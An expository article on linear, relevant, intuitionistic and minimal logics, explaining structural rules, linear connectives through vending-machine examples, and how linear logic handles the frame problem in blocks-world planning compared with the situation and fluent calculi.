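# Linear, Relevant and Constructive Logics for Reasoning about an Agent's Actions

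## What are linear, relevant, intuitionistic and minimal logic?

Linear, relevant, intuitionistic and minimal logic are systems of deduction that lack one or more rules of classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Classical logic allows a reasoner to use an assumption any number of times or not at all, to treat every statement as either true or false, and to infer anything from a contradiction. Logicians dropped these rules at different times and for mostly unrelated reasons, and the resulting systems differ considerably in what they can prove.

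These logics matter to the theory of action because an agent, whether a person or a program, can use a logic to work out what its actions would bring about. Classical formulas have no direct way to express that an action uses something up, as spending a dollar or burning fuel does. A description of an action must also cover whatever the action leaves unchanged, and the difficulty of doing this is called the frame problem. Agents that choose by searching for proofs about their own behaviour face a different kind of problem. Using Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own provability, such an agent can prove a correct but worthless conditional about one of its options and reject the option because of it. Researchers have tried weaker logics on both kinds of problem, and whether a logic helps depends on exactly which rules it lacks.

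### Sequents, weakening and contraction

A sequent is a statement of the form Γ ⊢ A, meaning "the conclusion A follows from the assumptions Γ". Γ stands for any list of formulas, and a comma adds a formula to the list. The connectives are → for "if … then", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". A proof starts with sequents of the form A ⊢ A and derives new sequents by rules, most of which concern one connective. For instance, the rule for → is that Γ ⊢ A → B holds exactly when Γ, A ⊢ B does, so one can prove "if A then B" by adding A to the assumptions and deriving B.

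Structural rules mention no connective. They apply to formulas of any shape and govern only how assumptions combine.

Weakening is the structural rule for adding an unused assumption: from Γ ⊢ A, infer Γ, B ⊢ A. For example, p ⊢ p yields p, q ⊢ p, and the conditional rule turns this into p ⊢ q → p. So "it is raining" entails "if Napoleon won at Waterloo, it is raining", although the proof never uses the assumption about Napoleon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* notes that anyone who dislikes this result could change the conditional rule or deny that p follows from p. A logic without weakening instead blocks the step that added q.

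Contraction is the rule that lets a proof use one assumption more than once: from Γ, A, A ⊢ B, infer Γ, A ⊢ B. For example, proving p → (p → q) ⊢ p → q requires using p twice to reach q, and contraction merges the two copies into one. This causes problems when p stands for money. Pientka (2025), in *Lecture 5 (Substructural Logic)*, imagines a shop where tea costs one dollar and coffee costs two, writes the prices as ordinary conditionals, and derives in a few lines that one dollar buys coffee, using the assumption "$1" twice.

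A substructural logic drops or restricts weakening, contraction or another structural rule. Exchange and cut hold in every logic discussed here. Exchange means that the order of assumptions does not matter. Cut chains proofs together, so if Γ ⊢ A and A, Δ ⊢ B, then Γ, Δ ⊢ B.

### Excluded middle, explosion and the vacuous conditional

Excluded middle is the law that A ∨ ¬A holds for every A. Its proof is easiest to follow in the notation of Gerhard Gentzen, who in 1935 allowed lists on both sides of the turnstile. There Γ ⊢ Δ means that if everything in Γ holds, something in Δ does. The proof takes three lines:

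1. p ⊢ p
2. ⊢ p, ¬p (move p across the turnstile and negate it)
3. ⊢ p ∨ ¬p

The second line of the proof has two formulas on the right. If sequents may have at most one formula there, the proof fails, and this restriction alone turns Gentzen's classical system into intuitionistic logic. The rules for "or" and "not" can otherwise stay the same.

Intuitionists accept the restriction because they assert "A or B" only when they have a proof of A or a proof of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* illustrates this with twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. The statement "for every number x, either there is a twin pair above x or there is not" is trivial in classical logic, but an intuitionist can assert it only with a method that settles the matter for any x. Searching upwards for the next pair doesn't qualify, because the search would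 never end if there were no next pair. L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, regarded the general law "A or not A" as equivalent to the assumption that every mathematical problem has a solution, which he rejected. Mathematicians have since solved some of the problems he used as examples, including Fermat's Last Theorem, but this doesn't affect his point about the general law. One benefit of the restriction is that a mechanical procedure can convert any intuitionistic proof of a closed statement "A or B" (one with no free variables) into a proof of A or a proof of B.

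Explosion is the rule that a contradiction entails everything: A, ¬A ⊢ B, for any B. In the classic argument for it, A entails "A or B", which together with ¬A entails B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, and nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed its conclusion. The entry also points out that a large database usually contains some inconsistent data, through typing errors or conflicting sources, and that a program that draws explosive inferences from it can return spurious answers to unrelated queries.

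In Gentzen's notation, explosion has a different proof, which shows that it is weakening applied to conclusions. From A ⊢ A we get A, ¬A ⊢ with nothing on the right, which means only that the two assumptions cannot hold together. Weakening on the right then adds B, giving A, ¬A ⊢ B.

A vacuous conditional is a conditional "if A then B" that a reasoner proves only by refuting A. The general pattern is ¬A ⊢ A → B. It is easy to confuse with explosion (A, ¬A ⊢ B) because the conditional rule converts each pattern into the other, so a logic with that rule has both or neither. But explosion does no damage until a theory's theorems include both A and ¬A, while a vacuous conditional can do damage when they include ¬A alone.

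Suppose a consistent description of Anna's day implies that she is not in Rome. Classical logic then proves both "if Anna is in Rome, the Tiber has run dry" and "if Anna is in Rome, the Tiber has not run dry". A contradiction appears only under the supposition that she is in Rome, and the conditional rule discharges that supposition at the end. Keeping a theory consistent therefore prevents explosion but not vacuous conditionals. This matters for an agent comparing its options, because it will not take most of them, and a theory that refutes "the agent does a" proves every conditional that begins "if the agent does a".

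Intuitionists disagreed about this inference, as Heerkens (2018) recounts in *Studies in Minimal Mathematics*. Andrei Kolmogorov objected that the principle "asserts something about the consequence of something impossible" and so could have no intuitive foundation, and Brouwer had similar objections. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting conceded that ¬p → (p → q) might not seem intuitively clear, but kept it as a more precise definition of "if". On his account, to assert p → q is to have a construction that would turn any proof of p into a proof of q. If p is refuted, there are no proofs of p to turn into proofs of q, so the refutation can count "in a sense" as the required construction. The philosopher Mark van Atten replied that this fits neither Heyting's own account of constructions nor Kolmogorov's. Heyting's defence looks like a stipulation, because it tidies the definition of "if" without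 supplying any way of getting from p to q.

### Six logics compared

Heyting published the rules of intuitionistic logic in 1930 to formalise the reasoning in Brouwer's mathematics. In 1937, Ingebrigt Johansson removed explosion from Heyting's system and called the result minimal logic. Relevant logic grew out of the demand that premises bear on the conclusion. The Russian logician Orlov axiomatised its best-known system, R, in 1929, but his work had no effect at the time. The subject took shape only after Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap took it up in the United States around 1960. Jean-Yves Girard introduced linear logic in 1987, after studying models of a programming calculus. Affine logic, which, unlike linear logic, keeps weakening, goes back at least to work by Grishin in 1981.

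| Logic | Weakening | Contraction | Excluded middle | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intuitionistic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Minimal | yes | yes | no | no, but every negated formula follows |
| Relevant (R) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Affine | yes | no | for one of two kinds of "or" | yes |
| Linear | only for marked formulas | only for marked formulas | for one of two kinds of "or" | only from the constant 0 |

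Explosion is weakening on the right, which explains most of the last column. Affine logic has weakening on both sides, so it has explosion. R and linear logic lack weakening, so they lack explosion. Intuitionistic logic has explosion because a sequent's right-hand side may be empty, and weakening can then add a formula there. Minimal logic lacks it because the right-hand side must contain exactly one formula.

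The row for minimal logic is qualified because the logic keeps a restricted form of explosion, in which a contradiction proves the negation of every statement. In minimal logic ¬A abbreviates A → f, where f ("falsum") is a constant with no special rules. A contradiction yields f. By weakening, f also follows from f together with any B, and the conditional rule turns this into B → f, which is ¬B. So if A is refuted, "if A then not B" follows for every B. Heerkens points out that relevant logic does not have even this restricted form of explosion.

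Unlike the other weaker logics, R keeps excluded middle. Many relevant logicians accept the classical treatment of double negation but object to premises that a proof doesn't use. Some information can still go unused in R, since it proves p from the single assumption "p and q". But R doesn't allow q to be added as a separate assumption that a conditional could later discharge. The inference from ¬A and "A or B" to B fails in both R and minimal logic, which blocks William of Soissons's argument.

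In linear and affine logic, whether excluded middle holds depends on which "or" is used. Without contraction and weakening, "or" splits into two connectives, ⊕ ("plus") and ⅋ ("par"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that A ⊕ ¬A is unprovable because a proof would have to establish one of the two sides, as in intuitionistic logic. A ⅋ ¬A is trivially provable, since it amounts to "A implies A".

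Linear logic also has two constants for falsity, ⊥ and 0. A and its negation together prove only ⊥, from which little follows, but any list of assumptions containing 0 proves anything. Someone who expresses "A is impossible" as "A yields 0" therefore brings back explosion and the vacuous conditional, which linear logic otherwise lacks.

### The linear connectives at a vending machine

*Linear Logic* (Lincoln, 1992) introduces the connectives with a machine that sells two brands of cigarettes. We can use sweets instead. Let D be "I have one dollar", C "I have a candy bar" and G "I have a gumball". Each item costs a dollar, so the price list consists of two sequents, D ⊢ C and D ⊢ G, each of which can be used any number of times.

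Classical and intuitionistic logic give the wrong result at once:

1. D ⊢ C and D ⊢ G (the price list)
2. D, D ⊢ C ∧ G (put the two purchases together)
3. D ⊢ C ∧ G (contraction)

Lincoln traces the mistaken conclusion that one dollar buys both sweets to an ambiguity in "and", which can mean that I have both things or that I have a choice between them. The two meanings are equivalent in classical logic, because weakening and contraction let us derive each from the other. Linear logic has a separate connective for each.

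The formula C ⊗ G (read "C tensor G") means having both C and G at once. Its rule divides the assumptions between the two parts: if Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ B, then Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B. Two dollars are therefore enough for a candy bar and a gumball (D, D ⊢ C ⊗ G), but one dollar is not. To prove D ⊢ C ⊗ G with this rule, we would have to use the single D for one part, say the candy bar, and then prove G from no assumptions. No other proof works either, because each line of the price list exchanges one item for one item, and no series of such exchanges turns one item into two.

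C & G ("C with G") means that one can choose either C or G. Its rule uses the same assumptions for both parts instead of dividing them: if Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A & B. The price list therefore gives D ⊢ C & G directly. Both halves of the proof use the same dollar, which is legitimate because the customer will carry out only one of them. From C & G one can derive C or derive G, but not both.

The remaining connectives cover the conditional, choices that belong to someone else, and things that do not run out:

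- D ⊸ C, the linear implication, means that using up one D yields one C. The price list in this notation is D ⊸ C and D ⊸ G.
- C ⊕ G means that one of the two is coming, but the choice is not mine. To prove it, proving C is enough. To make use of it, one must have a plan that works for C and another that works for G.
- !D ("of course D", or "bang D") is an unlimited supply of dollars. Weakening and contraction both apply to formulas with this mark, so !D can serve any number of times, including none.

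*A taste of linear logic* (Wadler, 1993) gives a good test for telling & and ⊕ apart, using a pizzeria and a bakery instead of a machine. Suppose the machine's gumballs sell out, so that D ⊢ G no longer holds. Then D ⊢ C & G fails, because the customer no longer has a choice, but D ⊢ C ⊕ G still holds, because the candy bar alone is enough to prove it. In general, C & G proves C ⊕ G in two different ways, and the converse fails. Neither C ⊗ G nor C & G proves the other.

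The reuse mark ! lets one assumption yield two sweets. Two dollars buy both sweets, so D, D ⊢ C ⊗ G. Marking each dollar as reusable gives !D, !D ⊢ C ⊗ G, and contraction then merges the two assumptions to give !D ⊢ C ⊗ G. Lincoln compares ! to a printing press for dollars, which the government has and citizens do not.

A less obvious use of the ! mark is in the price list. If a customer writes the prices as unmarked assumptions alongside the dollar, the resulting sequent D ⊸ C, D ⊸ G, D ⊢ C is unprovable, because the gumball's price is left over and linear logic has no weakening to discard it. Standing rules such as prices need the mark, as in !(D ⊸ C), !(D ⊸ G), D ⊢ C. The gumball's price can then go unused, and the candy bar's price remains available for a second dollar. Anyone who describes a world in linear logic has to decide, for each fact, whether it gets used up.

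Lincoln's fixed-price menu uses all the connectives in one formula, D ⊗ D ⊗ D ⊗ D ⊗ D ⊸ hamburger ⊗ Coke ⊗ !fries ⊗ (onion soup & salad) ⊗ (pie ⊕ ice cream), where each D is one dollar. The diner chooses between soup and salad (&), while dessert depends on what the kitchen has left (⊕).

The same vending machine example distinguishes the other substructural logics. In affine logic, a customer with two dollars can buy one candy bar and ignore the second dollar (D, D ⊢ C), which linear logic forbids. In R, contraction lets one dollar buy both sweets, but a customer with two dollars cannot buy a single candy bar and leave the other dollar unused. R is suited to checking whether an argument uses a premise, but it is the wrong logic for keeping accounts.

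Several logics without contraction or weakening came before linear logic. According to *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, Part I*, linear logic was new in allowing both rules back in a controlled way, through !. This makes it possible to translate intuitionistic logic into linear logic without loss. The ordinary conditional A → B becomes !A ⊸ B, or "given as many A's as needed, one B".

### Proofs as programs

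Constructive proofs correspond to computer programs, a correspondence named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard. Each formula is also a type, that is, a kind of data, and each proof is a program that produces data of that type. A proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, a proof of A ∧ B is a pair, and a proof of A ∨ B is a proof of one side with a label recording which. Simplifying a proof by removing detours through unneeded formulas is the same operation as running the program. Weakening corresponds to a function that ignores its input, and contraction to one that uses its input twice. Wadler's linear version allows neither for an unmarked input, so a program that feeds the same dollar into the machine for a candy bar and again for a gumball contains a type error, and a compiler could reject it before anyone ran it. Programmers can use this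 restriction to avoid copying data, since a program that holds the only reference to an array can safely overwrite the array in place. Reading programs as proofs depends on the programs halting. Wadler shows that a language with an operator for unrestricted recursion has a program of every type, and hence a "proof" of every proposition, which runs forever and produces nothing.

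## How does linear logic describe an action and what it leaves unchanged?

The formula D ⊸ C describes buying a candy bar, an action that uses up a dollar (D) and yields a candy bar (C). We also want to conclude that the customer is still wearing her coat after the purchase. In linear logic this follows from the rule for ⊸, whereas the standard classical description of change needs an extra axiom.

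### Frame axioms in the situation calculus

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the situation calculus, which describes change in classical logic. Because facts can change, each one is written with an extra argument for the situation in which it holds. For example, on(b, c, s) means that block b is on block c in situation s. Performing an action α in s leads to a new situation, do(α, s).

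Consider a robot hand and three blocks, a, b and c. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, use a standard version of this "blocks world" with two kinds of action:

- pickup(x) lifts block x off the table. The hand must be empty and x must be clear, meaning that no block is on top of it.
- stack(x, y) puts the block x that the hand is holding onto a different block y, which must be clear.

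The effect axiom for pickup(a) is that if the hand is empty in s, and a is clear and on the table, then the hand is holding a in do(pickup(a), s). Suppose that b is on c in s. The formulas on(b, c, s) and on(b, c, do(pickup(a), s)) concern different situations, and the second does not follow from the first in classical logic. To infer that b is still on c after a is picked up, we have to add a frame axiom, on(b, c, s) → on(b, c, do(pickup(a), s)).

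With three blocks, there are sixteen possible facts: six of the form "x is on y", three each of the forms "x is on the table", "x is clear" and "the hand is holding x", and one that the hand is empty. There are nine actions, three pickups and six ways to stack, which makes 144 pairs of a fact and an action. Each pickup changes three facts and each stacking changes four, so the fact changes in 33 of the pairs. Each of the other 111 needs a frame axiom, which states that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Adding a fourth block raises the number of frame axioms to 340. McCarthy and Hayes met this problem while formalising a phone call, when they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Variables shorten the written list, since "a block stays on the table when the hand picks up a different one" covers six cases, but a theorem prover still has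 to deal with those cases.

In *Plan Generation with the Linear Connection Method*, Fronhofer (1997) distinguishes three problems with frame axioms: longer descriptions, longer proofs and a larger search for proofs. He considers the larger search the most serious. For each goal fact, a planner that works backwards from the goal must consider the actions that create the fact and also every action that leaves it unchanged, because each action that leaves it unchanged has a frame axiom with that fact as its conclusion. If k actions leave the fact unchanged, the extra search for a plan of l actions is k + k² + … + kˡ. In our example, eight of the nine actions leave "b is on c" unchanged, so the formula gives 72 for a plan of two actions and about 300,000 for a plan of six.

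Early theorem provers did so badly on such problems that most researchers stopped using logic to generate plans. The planner STRIPS (1971) instead kept a list of current facts and gave each action a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. All other current facts stayed on the list. This works without frame axioms, but it is a feature of the program, and Fronhofer notes that nobody worked out a proof theory for it. Linear logic provides a proof theory for this way of adding and deleting facts.

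### States as multisets, actions as implications

In the linear encoding, a state is a multiset of facts, a collection where the number of copies matters but the order does not. We join the facts with ⊗ or, on the left of a sequent, with commas. Without contraction, two copies of a fact are not equivalent to one copy.

Große, Hölldobler and colleagues (1992) point out in *Equational Logic Programming, Actions, and Change* that multisets also reduce the number of states. Four quarters give 16 different sets but only five multisets, because a multiset records only how many quarters there are. With two lemonades, four dollars and four quarters, the number of states falls from 1,024 to 75. However, the description can no longer express which quarter is left in one's pocket.

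An action has the form !(preconditions ⊸ effects). For the blocks world, with "empty" for "the hand is empty", this gives:

- pickup(x): !(empty ⊗ table(x) ⊗ clear(x) ⊸ holding(x) ⊗ clear(x))
- stack(x, y): !(holding(x) ⊗ clear(y) ⊸ on(x, y) ⊗ empty), where x and y are different blocks

In the formula for pickup(x), clear(x) is on both sides because ⊸ uses up everything on its left, so a fact that an action checks but doesn't change must reappear on the right. The formula omits facts unrelated to the action. In stack(x, y), x and y must be different blocks because a block in the hand still counts as clear, and the hand could otherwise stack a block on itself.

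Actions, like the price list, need the ! mark. *Encoding of Planning Problems and Their Optimizations in Linear Logic* (Chrpa, Surynek and Vyskočil, 2009) matches the rules for ! to the number of times a plan performs an action. Weakening discards an action that the plan never uses, contraction copies one that it uses repeatedly, and dereliction turns !A into a single use of A. In the paper's example, a crane has to swap the boxes in two slots using a third, empty slot. This takes three lifts and three lowerings, so the proof needs three copies of each action.

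Performing an action corresponds to the rule for ⊸ on the left of the turnstile, which lets us infer Γ, Δ, A ⊸ B ⊢ C from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, B ⊢ C. Γ is the part of the state that the action uses up, and B is what the action yields. Δ is the rest of the state, which the action leaves unchanged.

### Deriving a plan for three blocks

Suppose that b is on c, that c and a are on the table, and that the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. As a formula, the goal G is on(a, b) ⊗ on(b, c) ⊗ ⊤. The constant ⊤ ("top") follows from any assumptions whatever, so it absorbs the facts that the goal does not mention. Let P stand for pickup(a) and S for stack(a, b), both without their ! marks. The derivation starts from the final state:

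1. on(a, b), empty, clear(a), on(b, c), table(c) ⊢ G. The facts on(a, b) and on(b, c) prove the first two parts of G, and the other three facts go to ⊤.
2. on(a, b) ⊗ empty, clear(a), on(b, c), table(c) ⊢ G. This joins the two effects of S into one formula.
3. holding(a), clear(b), clear(a), on(b, c), table(c), S ⊢ G. This is the ⊸ rule, applied to line 2 and to holding(a), clear(b) ⊢ holding(a) ⊗ clear(b).
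4. holding(a) ⊗ clear(a), clear(b), on(b, c), table(c), S ⊢ G. This joins the two effects of P.
5. empty, table(a), clear(a), clear(b), on(b, c), table(c), P, S ⊢ G. This is the ⊸ rule again, applied to line 4 and to empty, table(a), clear(a) ⊢ empty ⊗ table(a) ⊗ clear(a).
6. empty, table(a), clear(a), clear(b), on(b, c), table(c), !P, !S ⊢ G. This is dereliction, applied to both actions.

We can add the other seven actions to the assumptions by weakening, since they have the ! mark. This gives the sequent we wanted, with the initial state and all the actions on the left and the goal on the right.

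We read the plan from the proof by going from the last line to the first and noting each use of the ⊸ rule. Line 5 gives pickup(a) and line 3 gives stack(a, b). Chrpa and colleagues state that, for actions without negative preconditions, a plan exists exactly when the corresponding sequent is provable.

| Action | Used up | Produced | Passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup(a) | empty, table(a), clear(a) | holding(a), clear(a) | clear(b), on(b, c), table(c) |
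| stack(a, b) | holding(a), clear(b) | on(a, b), empty | clear(a), on(b, c), table(c) |

The fact on(b, c) is in every line of the proof, although no formula for either action contains it. It is part of Δ both times we apply the ⊸ rule. The goal depends on this fact, and the situation calculus would have needed two frame axioms to carry it from the first situation to the last. Hill and colleagues get the same effect in a related logic with a "frame rule", which they take from separation logic, a system for reasoning about computer memory. The rule extends a proof about a few facts to a larger state that contains them.

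Contraction would break this encoding by letting a proof use "empty" twice, so that if two blocks were on the table, the hand could pick up both. Weakening would be harmless, because the preconditions only require facts to be present, so forgetting a fact never makes a new action possible. Affine logic would therefore work as well as linear logic here, and putting ⊤ in the goal gives the same freedom to discard facts without changing the logic.

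Actions can also combine into larger ones. Eder, Hölldobler and Thielscher (1996), in *An Abstract Machine for Reasoning about Situations, Actions, and Causality*, treat actions themselves as resources and merge two actions when one produces something the other requires. Merging our two actions gives empty ⊗ table(a) ⊗ clear(a) ⊗ clear(b) ⊸ on(a, b) ⊗ empty ⊗ clear(a), or "move a from the table onto b". The fact holding(a) does not appear because the first action produces it and the second uses it up. In their own example, an agent called Gisela wants to watch television, and the action of turning it on combines walking over to the set, plugging it in and switching it on. Only the most basic actions have the ! mark, and the others exist only once the agent has put them together.

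According to Chrpa and colleagues, the encoding is accurate only if an action removes only facts that are among its preconditions and never adds a fact that already holds. Suppose that "paint a red" adds red(a) and someone paints the block twice. The state then contains two copies of red(a), and if a later action removes one of them to paint the block blue, the block is both blue and red. They fix this by pairing each fact with another that represents its absence and having the action remove whichever of the two is present. This pairing also allows negative preconditions.

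### Three versions of the idea and their equivalence

Wolfgang Bibel proposed treating facts this way in 1986, a year before linear logic appeared. Two other approaches followed within a few years, and Große and colleagues compare the three on one small problem. Bert wants a lemonade that costs 75 cents. He has a dollar note and a quarter, but the machine accepts only quarters. A cashier will change the dollar into four quarters. The plan is to get change and then buy the lemonade, which leaves Bert with two quarters.

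Bibel's version is the linear connection method. The connection method proves a formula by pairing atomic formulas in it with their negations (both are called literals). Bibel kept the formulas classical but required that a proof use each literal in at most one pair. Without this restriction, a proof could pair Bert's single quarter with all three quarters that the machine requires, and he would get his lemonade for 25 cents. Bibel did not at first explain what his restricted proofs meant, and the logician Robert Kowalski replied that if the system worked, "it deserves an explanation and it deserves a semantics". According to Fronhofer, Bibel and colleagues offered three semantics in 1989.

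Steffen Hölldobler and Josef Schneeberger represented the whole state as a single term. They joined facts with an operation ∘, for which order and grouping do not matter. Bert's starting state, a dollar and a quarter, is d ∘ q. A rule for an action replaces "preconditions ∘ V" with "effects ∘ V", where the variable V matches whatever else is in the state. For pickup(a) in our example, V would be clear(b) ∘ on(b, c) ∘ table(c), the same facts that were left untouched in the linear proof. ∘ must not be idempotent, meaning that q ∘ q must not equal q. Große and colleagues remark that otherwise getting change would create money from nothing.

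The third version comes from Masseron, Tollu and Vauzeilles, whose *Generating Plans in Linear Logic* establishes a correspondence between linear proofs and sequences of actions. They wrote each action as an extra axiom instead of a formula with the ! mark. The effect is the same, because a proof can use an axiom any number of times. For Bert the axioms are d ⊢ q ⊗ q ⊗ q ⊗ q and q, q, q ⊢ l, where l is the lemonade. Their version has no ⊤, so q, d ⊢ l is unprovable and the goal has to include the leftover change, as in q, d ⊢ q ⊗ q ⊗ l.

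Große and colleagues proved that the three approaches generate the same plans for every problem in which the preconditions and effects of actions are conjunctions of facts. Their proof converts derivations from one system into another, by induction on the length of the derivation. It covers Bert's problem, our three blocks and any other problem that can be described by listing the facts each action needs, removes and adds. It does not cover actions with an uncertain outcome, such as tossing a coin, but Bibel and Thielscher (1994) report in *Deductive Plan Generation* that suitably extended versions of all three approaches are equivalent for those problems too.

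The equivalence counts against the view that planning requires a non-classical logic, because Hölldobler and Schneeberger's system is a classical logic program with some equations about ∘. Weakening and contraction don't apply to its facts, because the facts are terms and classical logic's structural rules apply to formulas. Treating facts as resources makes frame axioms unnecessary, and we can do this either by changing the logic or by representing multisets of facts as terms. Linear logic has the more direct notation, since its connectives express that a resource is used up. Große and colleagues stress the classical program's practical advantage, which is that it runs in Prolog and combines with ordinary programming techniques.

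### Reiter's classical solution

Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 that the situation calculus can avoid the long list of frame axioms without treating facts as resources at all. His successor-state axioms, as White (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, presents them, state for each kind of fact exactly when it holds after an action. For "on" and "table" in our example they are:

- on(x, y, do(α, s)) ↔ α = stack(x, y) ∨ on(x, y, s)
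- table(x, do(α, s)) ↔ table(x, s) ∧ α ≠ pickup(x)

In words, x is on y after an action if the action put it there or if it was there already, since neither action takes a block off another block. x is on the table afterwards if it was there before and the action did not pick it up. Five such axioms, one for each kind of fact, replace all 111 frame axioms and the effect axioms. The theory also needs axioms stating when each action is possible and that different action names stand for different actions, but their number is not multiplied by the number of facts.

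So a short description does not require linear logic. *Towards State Update Axioms* (Thielscher 1998) calls successor-state axioms an optimal solution to this "representational" part of the frame problem. Defenders of the resource approach reply that there is also an "inferential" part, deriving what has stayed the same. With Reiter's axioms, a prover has to show separately that each unchanged fact persists through each action, whereas a linear proof carries the unchanged facts forward together. Fronhofer adds that Reiter's axioms do not shrink the backward search, because they imply the old frame axioms.

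He also names two sources of wasted work in the situation calculus that are unrelated to frame axioms. If the goal has two parts, the prover looks for a single situation in which both hold. It may find a plan for the first part that does not achieve the second, and have to start again. If an action produces two facts that the goal needs, the prover may also establish the action's preconditions twice. A prover for linear connection proofs instead keeps the second fact until it is needed.

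How much of this reply still holds depends on the task. Fronhofer himself says the explosion occurs only in backward search for a plan. If the planner works forwards, or only checks an existing plan, the extra work grows in proportion to the number of facts. Checking can also run backwards by what Reiter calls regression, which converts a question about the state after an action into an equivalent question about the state before it. To find out whether b is still on c at the end of our plan, we apply the axiom for "on" twice and look the answer up in the initial state. Even for backward search, Fronhofer mentions experiments that reduced k to 1 in the situation calculus by keeping track of which things must be different. He presents this as a modest result, since linear proofs have k = 0. But in his formula k = 1 is enough to avoid the explosion, because the extra search then equals the length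 of the plan.

The inferential problem can also be solved in classical logic. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) explains that this problem was the main reason for developing the fluent calculus, the later name for Hölldobler and Schneeberger's approach. The fluent calculus uses one axiom per action to update the whole state at once. Linear logic is therefore convenient for simple planning but not necessary, since other systems also give short descriptions and carry unaffected facts forward without any inference.

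### Indirect effects and constraints between facts

*On resources and tasks* (2013) presents a related logic in which an action is a command to one resource, so it has no effect on the others. For this reason, the paper describes the logic as free of the frame problem. That is true if the formula for an action mentions everything the action changes, but many actions have consequences beyond those in the formula.

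Fronhofer's example is carrying a briefcase, which also moves whatever is inside it. Suppose we write "carry the briefcase to the office" as !(at(case, home) ⊸ at(case, office)), and the state also contains in(letter, case) and at(letter, home). After the action, the briefcase is at the office, but the letter is still both in the briefcase and at home. The action leaves both facts about the letter unchanged because its formula doesn't include them. That was correct for on(b, c) in the blocks problem, but here at(letter, home) should have become at(letter, office).

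If we wrote a separate version of the action for each possible content of the briefcase, ten small objects would require 1,024 versions, because each object can be in or out. Each version would also need a condition that the remaining objects are absent. Otherwise the version for an empty briefcase would still apply when the letter is inside.

A more compact approach is to add a reusable rule that moves the letter to the office if the letter is in the briefcase, the briefcase is at the office and the letter is at home. But a proof can apply or skip a reusable rule, so the agent could prove that the letter arrives and also that it stays behind. Linear logic expresses what an agent can do with its resources, whereas an indirect effect happens whether or not the agent wants it to.

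The extensions that Fronhofer surveys therefore restrict which proofs count. In his own 1991 proposal, an action may have sub-actions, such as moving the contents, and a proof must include them whenever they are possible. Hölldobler and Thielscher instead allow several descriptions of one action and require the most specific one that applies. For example, dropping an object has a general description and a more specific one for fragile objects, in which the object breaks. A proof about dropping a vase must use the more specific one. Thielscher later added causal relationships to the fluent calculus. After each action, the system applies these relationships until the state satisfies all its constraints.

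Reiter's axioms handle the briefcase better. The successor-state axiom for location can include the clause "or the action carried the briefcase there and x was inside", which covers any contents. Whoever writes the axiom still has to anticipate briefcases, so the indirect effect doesn't follow from a general principle. But the axiom needs no restriction on proofs, because a classical formula can refer to the briefcase's contents without using them up.

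Constraints between facts cause a similar difficulty. A block cannot rest on two others at once, yet on(a, b) ⊗ on(a, c) is a well-formed linear formula, and a proof can start from it. Hill and colleagues rule out states in which the same fact is both true and false, but their rule does not exclude this state, since on(a, b) and on(a, c) are different facts. If the initial state obeys the constraint and every action preserves it, no impossible state will arise. However, we must establish separately that the listed actions preserve the constraint, and nothing in the encoding states that they do.

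Große and colleagues meet the same problem in a database of students, where no student should have two different grades for one course. They add a separate check at the end of each sequence of updates, and the program accepts the result only if the check finds no conflict. The check uses the surrounding classical program, not the rules for updates.

The constraint can be written in linear logic with the constant 0, as !(on(a, b) ⊗ on(a, c) ⊸ 0), but anything follows from 0. If a mistake in an action rule allowed the hand to put a on both b and c, the sequent for any goal would be provable, and a planner would treat the route to the impossible state as a plan for that goal.

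## How are choices, uncertain outcomes and several agents expressed?

In the blocks world, every action has one certain outcome and only the robot hand acts. When a machine might fail to deliver, or a second agent is involved, a description must also state who decides what happens. Among an agent's resources, A & B means that the agent chooses between A and B, as with the soup on the fixed-price menu, while A ⊕ B means that the environment chooses, as with the dessert.

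The roles swap when the formula is the agent's goal, because a goal is something the agent has to provide:

| Formula | Among the agent's resources (left of ⊢) | As the agent's goal (right of ⊢) |
|---|---|---|
| A & B | the agent picks | the agent must be able to provide either |
| A ⊕ B | the agent must be ready for either | the agent picks |

The rules for the left-hand side reflect this. From Γ, A ⊢ Z we can infer Γ, A & B ⊢ Z, so a plan for one alternative is enough. Inferring Γ, A ⊕ B ⊢ Z requires both Γ, A ⊢ Z and Γ, B ⊢ Z, so we need a plan for each alternative. As in the rule for proving A & B, both plans can use the same resources Γ.

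### A conditional plan for an unreliable machine

Suppose that the candy machine has become unreliable. When a customer inserts a dollar (D), it either drops a candy bar (C) or returns the dollar. A second machine sells gumballs (G) and always works. The two actions are:

- Try: D ⊸ C ⊕ D
- Buy: D ⊸ G

The customer has one dollar and would be happy with either sweet, so the goal is C ⊕ G. The proof goes as follows:

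1. C ⊢ C ⊕ G. A candy bar is enough for the goal.
2. C, !Buy ⊢ C ⊕ G. Weakening adds an action that this branch doesn't need.
3. D, Buy ⊢ C ⊕ G. This is the ⊸ rule, applied to D ⊢ D and G ⊢ C ⊕ G.
4. D, !Buy ⊢ C ⊕ G. This is dereliction.
5. C ⊕ D, !Buy ⊢ C ⊕ G. The ⊕ rule joins lines 2 and 4.
6. D, Try, !Buy ⊢ C ⊕ G. This is the ⊸ rule, applied to D ⊢ D and line 5.
7. D, !Try, !Buy ⊢ C ⊕ G. This is dereliction again.

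As before, we read the plan from the last line to the first. The customer tries the candy machine (line 6) and sees what comes out (line 5). If it is a candy bar, she stops (line 2). If it is her dollar, she buys a gumball (line 3). Each use of the ⊕ rule on the left becomes an "if" in the plan. The example also gives another reason to mark actions with !. The ⊕ rule requires the same remaining assumptions in both branches, but only one branch uses Buy, so the other must be able to discard it.

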